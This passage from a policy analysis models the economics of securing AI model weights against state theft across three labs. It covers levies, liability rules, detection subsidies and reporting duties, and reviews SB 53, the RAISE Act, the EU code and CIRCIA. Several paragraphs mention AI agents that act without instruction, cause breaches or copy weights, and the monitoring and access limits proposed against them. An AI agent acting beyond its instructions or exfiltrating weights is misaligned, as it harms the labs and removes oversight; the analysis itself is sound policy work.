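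A could also pay C directly. A gains 6.39 if C improves, and C needs only 0.81 in compensation, so both could benefit from a deal. But A would need to verify C's effort, and C is unlikely to want a competitor inspecting it. B would rather let A pay. If there were two weak labs, paying one would achieve nothing unless the other also improved, so each could hold out for most of the gain.

A levy would solve some of these problems. If A and B covered the 1.84 grant in proportion to their stakes, A would pay 1.23 and B 0.61, and both would still be much better off than before. New York already has a small levy of this kind. Its RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, charges large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering the law, but the money pays for oversight, not security.

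### Why strict liability fails and a standard of care works

It might seem simpler for courts to make the weakest lab pay for the harm that a theft does to the others. Under strict liability, C would have to compensate A and B after every theft, however careful it had been.

The trouble is that full compensation removes A's and B's reason to be careful. A's payoff becomes

20P + 20(1 − P) − x = 20 − x

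so A receives 20 whether or not a theft happens, and its own effort x is pure cost. A makes no effort, and neither does B. Since prevention depends on the smallest effort, theft is now certain, and nothing C does can help. The three labs were better off with no liability at all.

Varian finds that the same payment does no harm in his total-effort model, where the best outcome has only one agent working. Under the weakest-link rule everyone has to work, so he turns to a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care, and after a theft a lab pays for the others' losses only if it fell short of that standard.

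For the three labs, let the standard be the joint optimum of 2.37, and suppose A and B meet it. If C makes a smaller effort x, a theft costs it 30 in damages, so its payoff is

2P(x) − 30(1 − P(x)) − x

(Varian's paper has a plus sign before the damages, but his next step is correct only with a minus.) This payoff keeps rising until C reaches the standard. Just below the standard, C would expect to lose 3.37. At the standard, C owes no damages and loses only 0.55, so it complies. It has no reason to exceed the standard, because A and B don't exceed it either.

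A and B stay careful too, because they get no compensation for a theft that happens when everyone has met the standard. Lower-effort equilibria still exist, but Varian argues that the standard gives everyone an obvious target.

The standard can survive weak enforcement. C will comply as long as a shortfall leads to damages in at least about 9% of thefts. If it does so in only 5%, C will do better at an effort of 1.25, and the chance of no theft will fall to 0.71. A state that steals weights quietly could well keep the figure below 9%, because the victim may never notice and A and B would have to prove where the thief got the model. Inspectors have an advantage here because they can find poor defences before a theft.

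| Measure | C's level of protection | Chance of no theft | Change for C | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 | −0.81 | Inspection |
| 1.61 units of help, no conditions | 1.61 | 0.80 | +1.29 | 1.61 |
| Grant for 80% of C's spending | 2.30 | 0.90 | +1.03 | 1.84, plus checks on spending |
| Due-care standard of 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.906 | −0.86 | Courts |

A floor and a grant work well together. The floor makes C reach 2.30, and the grant means that C doesn't lose by complying.

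### Neglect, new companies and paperwork

Helping the weakest lab can reward it for neglecting its security. If the government promised to raise any lab that fell short to 2.30, all three labs would stop spending, and the bill would be 6.91 instead of 1.61. This is a good objection to open-ended promises, but a much weaker one to a grant that pays a share of the lab's own spending, because a lab that cuts its budget then gets less. The government should also base eligibility on size or revenue rather than poor security, because otherwise B might let its defences slip to qualify.

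A floor can also keep new companies out. In the example, C's payoff under the floor is −0.50, so C would do better to stop building frontier models unless the rest of its business makes up for the loss. A and B would then be safe at 0.90 and have one fewer competitor.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, but it also exempts the companies most likely to be the weak link. A start-up with little revenue could train a model that a foreign state wants to steal. In their findings, the legislators say that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that a further law may then be necessary.

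The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a better threshold for this purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing such a model. A floor with this exemption would cover a small company with a valuable model, and a grant could then help the company afford to comply.

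The hardest objection to answer is that a lab can comply without being secure. An inspector can confirm that a lab has a password policy, but has more trouble judging whether the lab would stop a skilled intruder. Suppose the floor makes every lab spend another 1.61, and half of that goes on measures that satisfy inspectors but don't improve security. The chance of no theft then rises only to 0.78. The labs still gain 4.0 in total, about half of what they would gain if all the spending were useful. Some waste is therefore tolerable, but a floor that required only paperwork would be worse than none, because it would cost money and might persuade the government that the problem was solved.

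Testing the result is a partial remedy. The EU code, as ASIS International explains, provides for regular independent security reviews and for checks that physical and network protections work. A minimum standard could require that a team of hired intruders fail to reach the weights within a set time, though another team might still succeed.

### One strong detector or several weak ones

For detection, whether to do the opposite and give the money to the best lab, as the best-shot rule seems to imply, depends on where the attacker goes. Suppose the government has 1.5 to spend. A already puts an effort of 3.00 into detection, and B and C put in none. The government can add 1.5 to A's effort, or give B and C detectors of 0.75 each.

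| Attacker's route | Chance of discovery if A gets 1.5 | Chance if B and C get 0.75 each |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs, detectors independent | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| All three labs, detectors fully overlapping | 0.989 | 0.95 |
| C only | 0 | 0.53 |

Even if the detectors overlap completely, spreading the money lowers the group's chance of detecting an attacker who visits every lab by only 4 percentage points, and raises its chance of detecting one who visits only C by 53 points. Concentrating the money on A is better only if the attacker visits all three labs at least 93% of the time. A careful attacker will try to avoid the lab with the best detection, so basic monitoring at every lab that holds valuable weights should come before an even better detector at A.

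The case for a single strong detector improves if it can watch more than one lab's network. An intelligence agency might learn of a campaign by spying on the attackers, even if they never target lab A. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that US intelligence agencies should look for state campaigns against AI developers and quickly pass on what they find, because companies lack the government's tools and legal powers and cannot deal with such attackers alone.

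If the government does want A to detect more, an unconditional grant won't help, because A will cut its own spending by the same amount. Paying 37.5% of A's costs would raise its preferred effort to 3.47, the best level for the three labs, at a public cost of 1.30. Varian's remedy for total-effort goods is a fine, equal to the others' losses, on the agent who can prevent failure most cheaply. Here A would pay 12 whenever a campaign went undiscovered, and it would also choose 3.47. But no lab would want to be known as the best detector if that made it liable for everyone else's losses, so the subsidy seems safer.

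Either A or B could end up as the only lab with a detector, and B's would be worse. The government could also announce, at almost no cost, that it expects A to build the detector. If B and C believe this and build nothing, A's best reply is to build one, although A would have preferred that B do it. Arce and Sandler study institutions that work this way, sending each member a signal about what to do that is in the member's own interest to follow.

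### When a public detector replaces a private one

A government that builds its own detector can make detection worse. Suppose it makes an effort of 2.5, which gives a 0.92 chance of discovering a campaign, and shares everything it finds. A gets 20 × 0.92 = 18.4 if it shuts down its own detector and relies on the government's, and 16.0 if it keeps its own. A therefore shuts its detector down, and the group's chance of discovery falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

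| Public effort | A's effort | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |

If public effort is below about 1.61, the public detector is too poor for A to rely on, and under the strict maximum rule it adds nothing. Between 1.61 and 3.00 it does harm. Above 3.00 it improves detection even though A stops its own effort. At an effort of 4, the government spends 4 and A saves 3.00, so the net cost is 1.0. The improvement is worth about 1.0 to the labs, so the benefit to them alone barely justifies the cost. If each undiscovered campaign would also do harm of 100 outside the labs, the improvement is worth 4.2.

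Crowding out is less damaging if the two detectors detect different traces and their efforts add up. A would then cut its effort from 3.00 to 0.5, but the chance of discovery would stay at 0.95, so nobody would be less safe. Public money would, however, be paying for detection that A used to buy itself.

A government can avoid the problem by looking for intrusions where A can't. Suppose 30% of campaigns never touch A, so its detector can't catch them. A therefore makes an effort of only 2.64, and the overall chance of discovery is 0.65. If the government adds an effort of 2.5 that covers only those campaigns, the overall chance rises to 0.93. A has no reason to cut back, because its own detector is as useful to it as before.

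So a public detector should either be better than the best private one or cover what the private ones can't see. An intelligence agency could reasonably do the second, but it may be poorly suited to watching traffic inside a lab's own network, which the lab knows much better. The government could also make secret warnings to A conditional on A keeping its detector running.

### Paying for the rest of the chain

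A discovery still has to reach the other labs, and they have to use it. In the earlier chain of steps, C applied warnings properly only 20% of the time, so its chance of being protected by one was just 0.057.

Raising the chance of discovery from 0.95 to 0.992, the best level when outside harm is 100, would raise C's chance only to 0.060. Helping C apply warnings 70% of the time, as B does, would raise it to 0.20. Some public money for detection should therefore go to people who can search C's records at night. They could also help with prevention, so a grant to C may improve both.

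An intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of a campaign, and an engineer without a security clearance can't use a classified warning. The Cipher Brief's article recommends both classified and unclassified channels. It also proposes security services designed for AI developers, modelled on CRISP, a US Department of Energy programme that supports electricity companies. A channel that reached only labs with many cleared staff would mostly serve A.

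### Making labs report, or paying them to

In the earlier example, A kept a discovery to itself because it would have gained 1.2 by warning C but lost 1.5 by disclosing. A penalty could make up the difference of 0.3, but only if the authorities learn that A knew. If they find out about one hidden discovery in ten, the penalty has to exceed 3. Protecting employees who speak up would make the authorities more likely to find out.

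A reward of slightly more than 0.3 for each useful warning would also persuade A to share, without anyone having to uncover its secrets. Labs might send worthless indicators to collect the money, so payment would have to depend on whether recipients found them useful.

Compulsory reporting may also discourage labs from looking for what they would have to report. If every discovery led to an official inquiry that lowered A's stake in discovery from 20 to 15, its chance of discovering a campaign would fall from 0.95 to 0.93. But if the duty also raised the chance that A shares a discovery from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance that another lab hears of a campaign would still rise from 0.57 to 0.84.

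Voluntary disclosure has been slow in 2026. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach by one of its agents, and Google took about four months to confirm one, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a security company executive. These were accidents with the companies' own AI agents, so the delays might differ if a foreign spy were responsible, but a spy could copy a very large model in much less than 84 days.

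Mandatory reporting makes most sense for a confirmed theft or break-in, because the event is fairly clear and an inspector could check it later. Requiring labs to report every suspicion is harder, because they have many and most turn out to be nothing. Suspicions are better suited to voluntary channels with legal protection and perhaps a reward. In both cases, the body that receives the reports should be required to pass indicators on to the other labs, since otherwise mandatory reporting mainly informs the government.

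### What existing laws and proposals would do

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. Both require large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, among other subjects, and to comply with it. Neither sets a minimum level of security, so C could promise an effort of 0.69 in its framework and still obey the law. A developer that fears penalties for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less, although it must publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

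The penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. California's cap is $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

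The findings in both laws mention developers "taking due care", which resembles Varian's remedy, but neither law creates a due-care standard that one lab could enforce against another. The RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations of the Act but leaves existing legal remedies in place.

The reporting duties in both laws would miss most thefts of weights. Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, or leads to the kind of catastrophe that the laws define separately. A state could copy a model and use it for years without triggering either duty. The original RAISE text was broader, covering theft or unauthorised access whenever there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

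When an incident qualifies, developers have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include network addresses or file fingerprints. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, but neither law provides a way to warn other labs. Each state will also publish a yearly summary without names, which will come too late to stop a campaign.

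The EU code comes closer to setting a security floor. Signatories name the attackers they intend to keep out and apply a list of security measures, including background checks on people who could reach the weights. A company that replaces a listed measure must explain how its alternative achieves the same purpose. The code also mentions RAND's report on securing weights as relevant guidance. But each company chooses which attackers to defend against, so two signatories could prepare for quite different ones.

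CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary, though the obligations in the EU's AI Act that it helps companies meet are binding. The code also has the most useful reporting rule for weight theft. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the company, within five days, even if nobody was injured. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

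In October 2026, three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and the standards institute NIST) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do. Its definition of these incidents excludes actions that an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the system is the source of such an incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity it is the target.

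The agencies recommend limiting what AI agents can reach and sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and they single out the copying of weights as a concern. These controls could also slow down a human thief who took over an agent's account. The agencies ask companies to notify the government and affected parties, but the guidance creates no new duty to do so.

A rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could fill part of the gap in reporting. National Law Review (2026) reports that companies in 16 sectors would have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. A serious loss of confidentiality can qualify, so a theft of weights probably would, even if it injured nobody. The sectors include information technology, so the rule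 should cover most frontier labs, though it generally exempts small businesses. As of 1 October 2026, a White House office was reviewing the rule, which will probably take effect in early 2027.

| Instrument | Main function | Must a lab report a weight theft that has injured nobody? | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published security promises | Generally no | 15 days, California's Office of Emergency Services |
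| RAISE Act | Published security promises | Generally no | 72 hours, New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | Security measures against a goal each company sets | Yes, for signatories | 5 days, AI Office |
| October 2026 guidance | Control of a lab's own AI agents | No new duty | None |
| CIRCIA rule (pending) | Incident reports | Probably | 72 hours, CISA |
| Critical infrastructure designation (proposed) | Public help for defenders | Not its main purpose | None stated |

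Only the last proposal might pay for C's security or for a better detector. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called on the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of protecting it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that designation gives a sector access to many federal services, often free, including help during an incident, security software and real-time threat intelligence. C needs these kinds of help to prevent a theft and act on a warning.

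Getting CISA chosen may be difficult. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected departments to fight over who would lead. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the White House's new AI security project had no visible role for CISA by early October. The nonprofit's definition of the sector also includes chips, data centres and the platforms that run AI models, so C would have to share the agency's limited time and money with many companies that hold no frontier weights.
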